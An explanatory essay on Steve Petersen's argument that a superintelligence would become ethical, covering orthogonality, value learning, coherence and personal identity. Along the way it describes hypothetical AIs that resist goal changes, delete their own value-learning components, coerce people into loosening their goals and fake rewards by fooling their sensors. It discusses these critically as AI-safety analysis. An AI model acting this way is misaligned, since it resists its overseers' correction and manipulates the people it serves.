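# Would a highly intelligent agent become ethical because it sees no sharp line between its own interests and others'?

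## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Some philosophers think the boundary between oneself and others is much less sharp than most people assume. On their view, a self-centred agent intelligent enough to see this would find no grounds for putting its own goals first, and so would come to act ethically even if nobody had built ethics into it.

The philosopher Steve Petersen developed this idea most fully in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). He was replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how a very capable machine might wipe out humanity without malice. Bostrom's best-known example comes from his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It imagines a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips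 as possible. This paperclip maximiser would turn first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories, and it would resist any attempt to change its goal. The example illustrates that great intelligence need not bring decent goals with it. Petersen argues that even the paperclip maximiser could end up as an ideally ethical reasoner.

### Intelligence, goals and reasons

The argument depends heavily on what "intelligent" means. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses it to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", which amounts to being good at achieving one's goals, whatever they are. A burglar who finds a way past every alarm is intelligent in this sense. Bostrom distinguishes intelligence from rationality because some philosophers hold that a fully rational agent would also have to respond to moral facts or avoid senseless goals.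 If "intelligent" included those requirements, the claim that intelligent agents become ethical would be true by definition, and we would learn nothing about machines from it.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with a further goal. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, illustrates the difference with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero came to value its queen, but only because having a queen usually helps it to win, and it will sacrifice the queen when that wins the game. Winning is its final goal, and keeping the queen is an instrumental one. Among people, money is the standard instrumental goal. If we ask someone why they want money, and then why they want the holiday it will buy, they eventually say something like "to feel good" and have no further reason to give.

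Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, nearly every point represents a possible agent. A superintelligence could cure diseases, or it could do nothing but count the grains of sand on a Philippine island. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which agents are possible in principle, not how easily an engineer could give a machine a particular goal. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, on which superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can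 exist.

The other terms concern whose good an agent pursues. Egoism is the view that an agent has ultimate reason to promote only its own good. An egoist might pull a drowning child from a pond for a reward, but the fact that the child will otherwise drown does not by itself give the egoist any reason to act. Prudence is concern for one's own future good as well as one's present good, as when someone who does not yet care about having a pension pays into one anyway. Egoists approve of prudence because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) explains, they hold that when a good arrives makes no difference by itself, so a small pleasure now should give way to a larger one later. Critics object that egoism is impartial between times but not between people.

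An agent-relative reason is one whose statement refers back to the agent who has it, such as "this would help me". An agent-neutral reason is one that anyone has, such as "this would relieve someone's pain". The difference can hide inside a single act. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, someone has a reason to phone a friend because the call would make the friend happy. Either of two principles might lie behind that reason:

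- For any person *p* and any act *A*: if *A* will make someone happy, *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- For any person *p* and any act *A*: if *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, *p* has reason to promote *A*.

If the principle is about making *someone* happy, the reason is agent-neutral, because the friendship is incidental and there would be just as much reason to call a stranger who would enjoy it as much. If the principle is about *p*'s friend, the reason is agent-relative, because the "if" clause mentions *p* and what counts as a reason therefore depends on who is deciding. Replacing "*p*'s friend" with "*p*" and "happy" with "better off" gives the egoist's principle. Utilitarianism, which says everyone ought to promote welfare no matter whose it is, is agent-neutral. Thomas Nagel drew the distinction in 1970 under the names "subjective" and "objective", and Derek Parfit introduced the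 present names in 1984.

### What would count as ethical, and for how many agents

"Ethical behaviour" can mean something more or less demanding here. Suppose a stranger is drowning, nobody is watching, and the stranger could never repay a rescue. An agent with equal concern for everyone gives the stranger's life the same weight as its own. An agent with some concern for others will accept a small inconvenience to save the stranger, though perhaps not serious danger. An agent that merely cooperates will walk on, because it treats others well only when it benefits from doing so.

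Egoists have often argued that cooperation is nearly always in one's own interest, and this is plausible among people of roughly equal power. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument depends on the other party being able to return a favour or retaliate. Humans might be unable to do either with a superintelligence, which Bostrom thinks could well be unrivalled and able to thwart any attempt to stop it. Mere cooperation would therefore give people very little protection, and a convergence on it would be a poor answer to the paperclip maximiser. Some real concern for others might be enough to keep everyone alive, provided that the agent's desire for paperclips did not outweigh it. Petersen goes further. He thinks a central challenge of ethics is to see others as on a par with oneself, and that a "superethical" agent would reason impartially over the goals of all creatures.

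The conclusion could cover every superintelligence, most of them, or only those of a certain design. The claim that every superintelligence would be ethical contradicts the orthogonality thesis, but the claim that most would be is compatible with it, because the thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are common. Leonard Dung draws this distinction in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* when discussing the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggested that learning about morality and learning about the rest of the world may depend on each other. If they do, highly capable systems might pick up moral abilities by default. The orthogonality thesis would still be literally true, but it would be much less alarming. The weakest claim is that only superintelligences of a certain design would be ethical. Bostrom does not dispute this, since he recommended in 2003 that designers give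 a superintelligence philanthropic values from the start.

Petersen has moved down this scale. The earlier paper concerns "any superintelligence", and in it Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will "automatically" be superethical at about 30%. That figure is Petersen's confidence in the general claim, not a forecast that three in ten superintelligences will be ethical. Four years later Petersen called the comfort that paper offered "pretty cold". The newer proposal is that designers should seed a machine with many simple values, chosen so that reasoning from them leads to plausible ethical principles. An agent seeded with other values could reason just as well and reach different principles.

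### The argument in six steps

Petersen's own summary divides the material a little differently, but the argument comes to this:

1. A superintelligence with a complex final goal must learn what that goal is, because no programmer can spell it out in advance.
2. To learn a final goal is to reason about it, which the agent does by adjusting its beliefs and goals together until they support one another as well as possible.
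3. This reasoning demands consistency over time. The agent's goals have to fit with those of its later selves, or its plans will come undone.
4. No sharp line separates the agent's later selves from other agents.
5. So the reasoning takes in everyone's goals, and the agent works out its own final goal by finding the best fit among all of them.
6. The agent acts on the result.

Petersen deliberately borrows much of this from Bostrom to make a case that Bostrom would find hard to reject. Bostrom already accepts that goals like ours are too complex to program by hand and that a machine would do better to learn them. He also holds that an agent has reason to keep its final goals stable, since it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still has them. Because software can copy itself, switch bodies and swap memories, Bostrom suggests that it may sometimes make more sense to identify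 software agents by their shared goals, as "teleological threads", than by their bodies or memories.

Petersen adds that a machine inherits its goal from its designers much as its successors will inherit the goal from it, so the designers' intentions bear on what the goal is. The paperclip maximiser can guess that people wanted paperclips to clip paper, which they cannot do once the machine has turned them into paperclips. The designers' goals also came from somewhere, and according to Petersen, the machine arrives at the goals of people in general by tracing those origins further back. Where those goals conflict, it deals with them as it deals with conflicts among its own.

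The argument therefore depends mainly on steps 4 and 5. Someone could accept everything Petersen takes from Bostrom and still ask why another agent's goals should help *settle* one's own. The other agent's goals might simply be facts about the world to plan around, like the weather.

Petersen points out a gap in step 1. Engineers might be able to specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy, shape and permitted sizes, and tell the machine to make as many of those as it can. The machine would then have nothing to learn about its final goal, so the rest of the argument would not apply to it. Petersen is slightly inclined to think that a genuine superintelligence could not have so simple a goal, but concedes that if it could, "we would still be in serious trouble". So even if steps 2 to 6 are sound, they cover only superintelligences that have to learn their final goals.

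Petersen observes that a conjunction of plausible claims is considerably less plausible than any one of them. If each of the six steps had an 82% chance of being true, given the steps before it, the chance that all six were true would be 0.82⁶, or about 30%. Petersen doesn't give such a breakdown, but it shows roughly how confident one must be in each step to reach even 30% for the whole argument.

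### Starting from goals or starting from interests

The six steps make up a goal-based argument. They begin with an agent that does not fully know what it wants, and they do not require it to be selfish. The paperclip maximiser is not an egoist. It wants paperclips, not its own welfare, and would melt itself down for the last few if that raised the total. Its reason for acting, "this would make more paperclips", does not refer to the agent, so it has the form of an agent-neutral reason. An argument against egoism would therefore not change how it acts.

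An older, interest-based argument is aimed at agents that do begin as egoists. The egoist gives its own future good special concern, naturally enough, because its future self is the same individual and other people are not. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, gave this reason its classic form, holding that common sense takes the distinction between one individual and another to be "real and fundamental". If the egoist finds that the distinction is neither deep nor sharp, it loses its reason to favour itself, and its policy of promoting one individual's welfare starts to look arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this policy to promoting the welfare of blue-eyed people only, which would need a justification that nobody has supplied.

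It is less clear whether the agent has gained a reason to help anyone else. An agent that stops seeing its future self as special might extend its concern to everyone, or it might only care less about its own future. Step 6 is also a difficulty, because the former egoist has arrived at a belief about what it has reason to do, and Dung argues that an agent can understand morality perfectly well and remain unmoved by it. This step is easier for the goal-based argument, because its reasoning produces a final goal, and agents act on their final goals as a matter of course. Its difficulty comes at step 5, where it has to show that other agents' goals belong in the reasoning to begin with.

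Petersen's argument is about goals, but it draws on philosophers who wrote mostly about persons and their interests. Parfit challenged the sharp line between oneself and others. He argued that a person's existence over time consists only in physical and psychological facts, such as memories and intentions carried forward, and in no further fact. Petersen thinks software will make this vivid. Once a program has split into two running copies, there may be no fact about which of them made the original plan.

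Nagel argues for altruism by analogy with prudence. A prudent person acts on the recognition that the present is only one time among others. Each person is likewise only one among others, and Nagel concluded that altruism, like prudence, is a basic rational requirement on desire and action. If he is right, an agent could get from step 3 to something like step 5 while still seeing a sharp line between itself and others.

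Petersen thinks Christine Korsgaard gives the best defense of the Kantian view that being an agent with a consistent policy for acting is enough to make one ethical. That view would guarantee the conclusion without step 4, but Petersen considers it too controversial to build on. Korsgaard also has a reply to Parfit that threatens step 4. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard argues that even if there is no deep sense in which a person is identical to whoever will occupy their body next year, the person still has reasons to regard the two as the same agent, and that these reasons are "not metaphysical, but practical". An agent could then agree with Parfit about what selves are and still have good grounds for treating its own future differently from everyone else's.

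## How an agent could learn its final goals by reasoning

The first two steps of Petersen's argument concern an agent that does not fully know what it wants. Its designers give it a rough goal, and it works out the rest by reasoning. Neither claim is obvious, because "Make as many paperclips as possible" sounds like a complete instruction, and a well-known argument going back to David Hume seems to show that nobody can reason their way to a final goal.

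### What counts as a paperclip

A machine that maximises paperclips has to decide what counts as a paperclip. Petersen asks about staples, C-clamps and simulated paperclips, as well as clips that would snap as soon as anyone used them and clips only 20 nanometres long, thousands of times less than the thickness of a sheet of paper. The manager of a paperclip factory never has to think about these cases, but a machine seeking the highest possible count does, because a tonne of steel yields far more clips if each one is too small to see.

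The most important question for us is whether an ordinary-looking clip still counts when nobody is left to use it. If a clip must have some chance of being useful to count, the machine has a reason to leave people alone.

Engineers could settle some of these questions in advance, but there would always be more. Giving the machine a sample clip and telling it to make "things like this" doesn't help much either, because a clip can be like the sample in its shape, its history or the dust on its surface.

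In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) explains that the gaps are dangerous because a system that maximises one quantity will often push whatever its goal leaves out to an extreme. Soares's example is a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train a machine to recognise happy faces and voices, and then have it bring about as many as it can. The goal leaves out how big the happy-looking things should be and whether they feel anything, so the best strategy is to build huge numbers of tiny puppets that take little material to make. Banning puppets would only lead the machine to the next-best way of raising the count, such as drugging people. Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw.

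### Hume's dilemma

If the programmers cannot finish specifying the goal, the machine has to do it. Machines routinely learn instrumental goals by testing what helps them achieve a further goal. AlphaZero, for example, learned to protect its queen because it won more games that way. But a machine can't learn a final goal like this, because there is no further goal to judge it by.

Suppose the paperclip maker starts out counting every clip and later decides that only usable clips count. If it made the change because its designers wanted usable clips, then its final goal all along was to give its designers what they wanted. If it made the change for no reason, the change was arbitrary, and we wouldn't call it learning any more than we would if a blow to the head changed what someone wants. So an agent that revises a goal, with or without a standard to judge it by, has not learned a new final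 goal. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after Hume's view that beliefs cannot change our goals unless some other goal is already in place.

People do seem to learn final goals, though. In *A Christmas Carol*, Ebenezer Scrooge stops living for money and starts living for good cheer, and most readers think he now better understands what matters. A follower of Hume can say that Scrooge wanted happiness from the start and merely found a better means to it. Petersen replies with Aristotle's observation that calling happiness the chief good is a platitude until someone says what happiness is. Scrooge had to work out what happiness consists of. It is hard to say whether he found a means to an old goal or decided what the goal was, and Petersen doubts that there is a sharp line between the two.

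### Filling in a vague goal

Specificationism is the view that some reasoning about what to do consists of making vague goals more definite. *Specificationism* (Millgram, 2008) gives the example of Aramis, a transport system on which French public bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. The passenger would sit down, punch in a destination and read the paper until the seat arrived, with no stops or changes. Many commuters would want that built, but the engineers had to finish deciding what Aramis was before anyone could order a part for it.

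Petersen credits Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins with the key early papers. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, reads Aristotle as connecting choice with "different specifications of man's end", so that self-indulgent people's choices reveal what they have misunderstood. Henry Richardson later defended reasoning about ends in a book, and Eugene Garver's review of it illustrates the idea with someone who sets out to become a doctor. The more this person sees of medical training and work, the better law school looks. Working out what pursuing their original end would involve leads them to replace it with one they now think is better.

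If reasoning can fill in a goal in several ways, the agent needs a standard for choosing among them. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, proposes specifying a goal in the way that fits best with all our other goals. Petersen gives much the same answer to Hume's dilemma. The standard is overall coherence, which has enough content to guide the reasoning but is too formal to be another goal.

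An agent can also have a selfish reason to do this kind of thinking. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare wild orange. Neither sees sharing it as better than fighting for all of it, until they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. London and Mohseni prove that an agent who is unsure what such reflection will reveal can expect to gain from it. Suppose "share the orange" covers two equally likely arrangements that the baker would value at 80 and 20. The baker values sharing at 50 before distinguishing them, and afterwards can hold out for the arrangement worth 80.

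The proof assumes that the agent's present valuation of an option equals the average of the valuations it expects to have after reflecting. This assumption fails for an agent that foresees reflection turning it against its favourite plan. Soares describes such a machine, which might delete its value-learning component because further training would lower its rating of the outcomes it currently prefers. An agent that is able to revise its goals might therefore have no motive to do so.

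### Coherence as a calculation

*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) gives the vague words "fit" and "coherence" an exact meaning. Petersen compares the calculation to planning the seating at a wedding. The planner estimates how well each pair of guests would get on, then tries different arrangements, looking for the highest total without fixing anyone's seat first.

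Thagard and Verbeurgt begin with a set of elements, which can be beliefs, goals or actions. The task is to accept some and reject the others.

- If two elements support each other, there is a positive constraint between them. Accepting both satisfies it, and so does rejecting both.
- If two elements conflict, there is a negative constraint between them. Accepting one and rejecting the other satisfies it.

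Each constraint has a weight that represents its strength. A division's score, *W*, is the total weight of the constraints it satisfies, and the most coherent division has the highest *W*. In practical reasoning, an action and a goal support each other if the action helps achieve the goal. Two actions conflict if nobody could do both, such as going to Paris and London at the same time.

Imagine a paperclip maker with four elements to sort:

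- **Usable:** only usable clips count.
- **Any:** any clip counts.
- **Paper:** people wanted clips to hold paper together.
- **Tile:** cover the planet with clips.

"Usable" supports "Paper", and "Any" supports "Tile". "Usable" conflicts with both "Any" and "Tile". Each of these four constraints has a weight of 1. If the machine accepts "Usable" and "Paper" and rejects the other two, it satisfies all four constraints, so *W* is 4. But *W* is also 4 if it accepts "Any" and "Tile" and rejects "Usable" and "Paper". Swapping everything accepted with everything rejected never changes the score, so coherence alone gives no reason to prefer a set of views over its mirror image.

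Thagard and Verbeurgt avoid this by giving some elements priority, without guaranteeing that they are accepted. In science, these are the results of observation and experiment. Suppose the paperclip maker has strong evidence about why people wanted clips, which adds 5 to any division that accepts "Paper". Suppose it might also have a built-in drive towards sheer numbers, which would add 2 to any division that accepts "Any".

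| Accepted elements | *W* with the evidence | *W* with the evidence and the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Usable, Paper | 9 | 9 |
| Any, Tile | 4 | 6 |
| Any, Tile, Paper | 8 | 10 |

If the machine has only the evidence, it decides that only usable clips count. If it also has the drive, the most coherent thing for it to do is cover the planet with clips, even though it believes people wanted them for holding paper. This involves no factual or arithmetic mistake. Soares points out that people treat evolution similarly. We understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but we don't conclude that contraception is abhorrent.

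Petersen accepts that an agent cannot pursue coherence for its own sake and must start with some goals. Thagard and Verbeurgt see a particular difficulty for ethics here, because observation connects a scientific theory to the world, but it is less clear what could do the same for a judgment such as "it is permissible to eat some animals but not people".

An older objection to coherence is that it is circular, because we use each element to justify the others and the others to justify it. Thagard and Verbeurgt reply that the calculation does not go from one element to the next. One method uses a simple neural network, with a unit for each element and a link for each constraint. All the units adjust to one another at once until they stop changing, and the method accepts the elements whose units end up active.

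The amount of computation is a more practical worry. With 100 elements there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible divisions, more than a million trillion trillion. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that probably no efficient method can always find the best answer. Even a superintelligence would have to approximate. They also show that one approximation method reaches at least 87.8% of the best possible score. But in the example without the drive, the planet-covering division scores 8 out of a possible 9, or about 89%. In a larger problem of the same kind, an approximation that close to the best score could still settle on a disastrous goal.

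Small changes, such as the drive, can also flip the result. For a similar reason, *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001) argues that coherence is not enough for rationality unless it includes some stability over time. Otherwise an agent might keep rebuilding its goals as circumstances changed and never carry out a plan.

### A machine that is unsure what it wants

Bostrom's preferred design for learning goals adapts a proposal by Daniel Dewey. It relies on utility functions, which assign each possible world a number for how good it is. Dewey's idea, as the LessWrong article *Value learning* explains, was to give the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, instead of a single function to maximise. The value learner then scores a world *w* like this:

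Score of *w* = sum over all candidates *i* of [ *Uᵢ*(*w*) × P(*Uᵢ* is the right one, given *w*) ]

The machine multiplies the value that each candidate goal assigns to the world by the probability that this goal is the right one, then adds up the results. Suppose the paperclip maker has two candidates, "any clips" and "useful clips", and is choosing between covering the planet in paperclips and producing a modest number.

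| | Value on "any clips" | Value on "useful clips" | Total with weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tile the planet | 100 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Modest production | 40 | 90 | 70 | 50 |

With a weight of 0.4 on "any clips" and 0.6 on "useful clips", the machine chooses modest production, which scores 70 against 40 for tiling. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it chooses tiling, which scores 80 against 50. It switches to tiling when the weight on "any clips" passes 0.6.

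The machine also has a reason to find out which candidate is right. If it knew, it would tile in the first case and get 100, or produce modestly in the second and get 90. At weights of 0.4 and 0.6, that averages 94, which is 24 more than it can expect by acting now. Petersen counts this as coherence reasoning because the machine uses its beliefs to work out its goal, and also uses its current guess at the goal to decide which facts to look for.

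The agent would get much of its evidence from people. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that a learner can infer what people value from their other values as well as from their behaviour, because people value many things as means to something else. For example, a machine that knows offices use paperclips to keep documents tidy, and why they value tidy documents, can guess that they would have no use for a paperclip too small to see.

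But the machine's restraint depends on how the candidates measure value. If tiling scored 10,000 points under "any clips" instead of 100, because the planet would yield that many more clips, the machine would tile even if it gave that candidate a probability of only 1%. Uncertainty therefore protects us only if no candidate can dominate the decision just by scoring outcomes on a larger scale.

The machine could also tamper with the evidence. The formula uses the probability of each candidate *given the world that the machine is scoring*. Suppose the machine could pressure people into announcing that any clip will do, and that this announcement would raise the probability of "any clips" to 0.8. Extracting the announcement and then tiling would score 80, compared with 70 for producing modestly and leaving people alone. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking,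 because the agent changes what it wants to suit what it can get. The computer scientists Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter showed that a related design would have this incentive. They proposed a remedy but were not confident that it would work in general.

### The standard that stays fixed

The formula depends on the probability that a candidate is "the right one", so it needs a standard for what counts as right. Bostrom calls this standard the value criterion. In one of his examples, the criterion is to realise whatever values he has described in a sealed envelope. The machine would study Bostrom and improve its guesses about what he wrote, but it would never question whether to realise those values. *Value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong post, makes the related point that the agent's probability distribution already defines which observations can change its utility function.

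Hume's dilemma seems to return, with the value criterion as the real final goal. Bostrom accepts this, writing that "learning does not change the goal" but only the machine's beliefs about it. Petersen is willing to agree because an agent that starts with an obscure goal and arrives at a more exact version of it has still learned something important. He allows that we could call maximal coherence the agent's true and unlearnable goal, the "umpire" that settles conflicts between everything else. Richardson rejects an umpire and thinks the person deliberating, not an ultimate principle, decides when to stop. Petersen doubts that this makes sense for a machine, or for people if they are biological machines.

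Petersen's reply is enough to save the word "learn", and I see no reason to insist on a stricter use of it.

 

It gives less support to the larger argument, because the designers determine whose goals matter to the machine when they choose its criterion, before it does any reasoning. The machine with the envelope would attend closely to Bostrom and to anyone who could shed light on his values, and it would ignore everyone else. In another of Petersen's examples, the criterion is to do whatever humans find most rewarding, so everyone would matter from the start.

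### Blending one goal from many

*Machines learning values* is partly about where a suitable criterion could come from. A single simple reward will not work, because a clever machine can get it without doing what the designers intended. If the paperclip maker gets a reward whenever its cameras show a large pile of clips, it can tape a photograph of one over the lens.

Petersen proposes giving the machine many simple goals at once. It might get rewards for the sight of clips, the feel of wire passing through its machinery and the tinkling sound of clips landing on a pile. Each of these is easy to fake, but faking them all without making clips is harder. Petersen gives the example of a frog that snaps at small dark moving things and sometimes swallows a metal ball. It is unclear whether the frog is after flies or just dark specks. If it also responded to warmth, smell and sound, and moved elsewhere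 when it kept catching metal balls, the claim that it wanted flies would be much more plausible. Human evolution seems to have worked the same way. People get separate rewards for eating, having sex and caring for children, and on average they end up reproducing.

The simple goals will sometimes conflict, which gives the machine something to work out. Petersen's illustration is Howard Raiffa, an expert on decision theory who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored the options on ten objectives. Petersen imagines a version with three:

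| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Harvard wins by 67 to 61 if the three objectives have weights of 5, 3 and 2, but Columbia wins by 69 to 61 if the weights are 3, 3 and 4. Petersen thinks that people agonise over such choices because some combinations really are better for them, and that this suggests there is a further value, such as happiness, which they do not fully understand. The agonising is fairly weak evidence, since people would also agonise over a choice with no right answer if they thought it had one.

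To teach a machine to care about human happiness, designers might reward it for smiles, laughter, contented sighs, people's own reports and the absence of coercion. Petersen hopes that as the machine tries to balance these, it would come to suspect that one thing lies behind most of them and investigate it. A machine could learn ethics in a similar way. If it started with a basic aversion to violence, it might conclude that wider principles justify some violent acts, much as people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases to fit one another.

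Nobody knows which simple goals, in what proportions, would produce this result. Petersen calls this the recipe problem. A cook can improve a recipe by trial and error, but Petersen warns that if we get a superintelligence wrong the first time, we probably won't get another try.

### Goals with nothing left to learn

Petersen concedes that none of this applies to a machine whose designers have specified its final goal completely. He gives some reasons to doubt that a superintelligence could have such a goal. What an agent wants may depend partly on the means it could use, in which case an agent with an enormous range of means would have a complicated goal. Or a simple goal might become complicated when the agent revised its basic picture of the world.

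An example from Soares supports the second suggestion. Programmers want a machine to produce diamond, which they define as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. This definition depends on a theory in which atoms are basic objects, though it looks complete. The machine then develops a better physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. It looks for carbon atoms among the basic objects and finds none. Every likely outcome now seems to contain no diamond, so the machine is indifferent between them and acts on the tiny remaining chance that carbon atoms are basic after all.

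This gives the machine something to learn, but not the sort of thing Petersen's argument depends on. The machine has to discover that a nucleus with six protons belongs to what its programmers called a carbon atom, and then it can go back to turning everything into diamond. One open question about paperclips was whether a clip counts if nobody is left to use it, and a machine can hardly answer that without thinking about what people want clips for. The definition of carbon doesn't require it to think about people's purposes.

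## From the agent's own future selves to everyone else's goals

Steps 3 to 5 of Petersen's argument lead from an agent's own later selves to the goals of every creature. They start from a puzzle about a man who doesn't mind the thought of future pain if it will come on a Tuesday.

### Future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a man who cares a great deal about his future pains and pleasures, unless they will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He fully understands his situation, including that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that "Tuesday" is only a name on a calendar.

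Parfit thinks this man is irrational, because the fact that agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. The same goes for a man who gives generously when a fire or flood strikes people within a mile of his home but won't help people a quarter of a mile further out, since he also draws an arbitrary line. If final goals can be irrational in this way, making paperclips out of people might be irrational too, and we could hope that a superintelligence wouldn't want to.

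Parfit's view gives this hope little support. He allows that someone with no concern for others, though deplorable, may not be irrational. He objects to caring a lot about some people and very little about others when only their position differs. The paperclip maximiser doesn't do that, since people everywhere are equally useful to it as raw material.

Bostrom replies more directly that the Tuesday man, whether or not he is irrational, could still have "impeccable instrumental rationality". For example, he could choose his surgeon and plan his recovery flawlessly. The orthogonality thesis is only about this kind of skill, so an example of an irrational goal doesn't count against it.

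Petersen's case would be stronger if an agent could discover a mistake like the man's just by checking its own preferences for consistency. The blog post *Natural Arbitrariness* (2010) associates a view like this with the philosopher Michael Smith, who faults such preferences for drawing arbitrary distinctions. But the post also quotes Parfit's later answer that a preference is arbitrary only when no facts about the things being compared give us a reason for it. To see that the day of the week is irrelevant to how bad a pain is, an agent must already know something about which facts are reasons, and it can't learn that by checking for consistency.

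### A person at war with herself

Petersen thinks the Tuesday man fails even by Bostrom's standards, which include goal-content integrity, the principle that an agent has an instrumental reason to keep its final goals stable.

Petersen's example comes from the philosopher Sharon Street, who described an otherwise intelligent person who doesn't care what happens to her on future Tuesdays. Street calls her Hortense and describes her as "a person at war with herself". On Monday, Hortense books a painful operation for the next day to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when she wakes up on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel it, so she has to prevent herself from doing that. She might hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. But on Tuesday she will remember every detail of the plan and try to get round it, so on Monday she has to plan for that too.

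Hortense seems to change her final goals twice a week, which violates goal-content integrity, and Petersen concludes that she doesn't have one odd final goal. She could avoid the trouble by paying for the anaesthetic, but then she would be behaving as the rest of us do, even if her reasoning were different. Petersen argues more generally that a settled plan needs the cooperation of one's future selves.

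This is a good argument against being Hortense, but it is much less clear that it gives her a reason to respect what her Tuesday self wants. Suppose that on Monday she could take a pill that would keep her indifferent all through Tuesday. The operation would go ahead, and her Monday goals would be met. Goal-content integrity gives her a reason to take the pill. A machine that can rewrite its own code can always do the equivalent, so it can make its future selves keep its current goals without compromising with them.

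The principle doesn't favour decent goals over terrible ones either. A paperclip maximiser that wants paperclips every day has no trouble cooperating with its future selves.

Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. Others may be able to inspect its goals and may make deals only with an agent that values promise-keeping for its own sake. Others may also have preferences about its goals, which it could have reason to satisfy or frustrate. It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it may delete part of a goal because storing that part takes more resources than it is worth. An agent could acquire real concern for others through some of these changes, but it would make them because of the goals it already had. If it gained nothing by earning other people's trust, for instance, it would have no need to become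 trustworthy.

### An agent who is consistently strange

Street was in fact defending indifference to future Tuesdays, and Hortense is only one of her two characters. Richard Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, calls the other one Indy. Because of some bizarre evolutionary history, Indy's psychology changes every seven days. On Tuesdays he still feels pain, but he is as detached from it as a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He doesn't mind the pain beforehand, at the time or afterwards, so his selves at different times don't conflict over it.

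Chappell replies that Indy cares about suffering and happens not to suffer on Tuesdays, so he isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If we locked him in a dungeon with no calendar, he could notice one morning that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. Petersen agrees, and accepts that Indy is coherent because he always avoids the distress that pain normally causes.

To separate suffering from the day of the week, Chappell imagines a machine that can give someone any experience. Indy must choose between two sessions:

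- On Tuesday, the machine makes him suffer intensely. It also makes him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain.
- On Wednesday, the machine makes him suffer moderately.

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on every day, including Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he really is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and Chappell still finds that irrational.

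Suppose someone does choose Tuesday, and would make the same choice on any day of the week. Unlike Hortense, this person has goals that don't change overnight, so they don't need to hire thugs. If they are irrational, it is because the day of the week doesn't matter, as Parfit argues, and not because they undermine their own plans. The paperclip maximiser also has a strange goal and keeps it, so Hortense's troubles give it no reason to change that goal.

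### When is it the same agent?

Petersen also uses Hortense to suggest that someone who pictures a future self with fundamentally different final goals is arguably picturing a different person. For humans such cases are mostly imaginary, but with software the question would come up constantly.

Suppose a program decides at noon to inspect a wire mill at three o'clock. At one o'clock it copies itself, and both copies remember making the decision. At two, an engineer gives one copy a new final goal and merges the other with a program that knows more about wire. There may be no right answer to which program at three o'clock is the one that made the plan. Bostrom thinks a population of such programs might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate people.

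Bostrom's teleological threads track an agent by its goal. The copy that wants something new has left the thread, however much it remembers. The merged program is still on it, and so is any program that the others build to pursue the same goal. The plan succeeds as long as one of them inspects the mill. Bostrom suggests that for such agents, preserving the goal might be a key part of survival.

Today's language models already make it hard to count agents. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several things we might be talking to when we use a chatbot. One candidate is the model itself, but it takes part in huge numbers of conversations and behaves very differently across them. Another is the hardware, but a single chip can handle several conversations at once, and a single conversation can move from New York to Texas to California from one step to the next.

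Beckmann and Butlin think a stronger candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, instead proposes an entity that belongs to a conversation's thread of memory and can continue even if the company switches models halfway through.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anything persists through the conversation, arguing that only the transcript and the unchanging model connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also passes along much of its earlier processing. Llama 3 70B is much smaller than the leading language models, yet when it predicts the 101st token (a word or piece of a word), it draws on the previous 100 positions through 64,000 channels, each carrying 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the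 idea that the mind is a persona, a character the model adopts, which might be confined to one conversation or extend across many.

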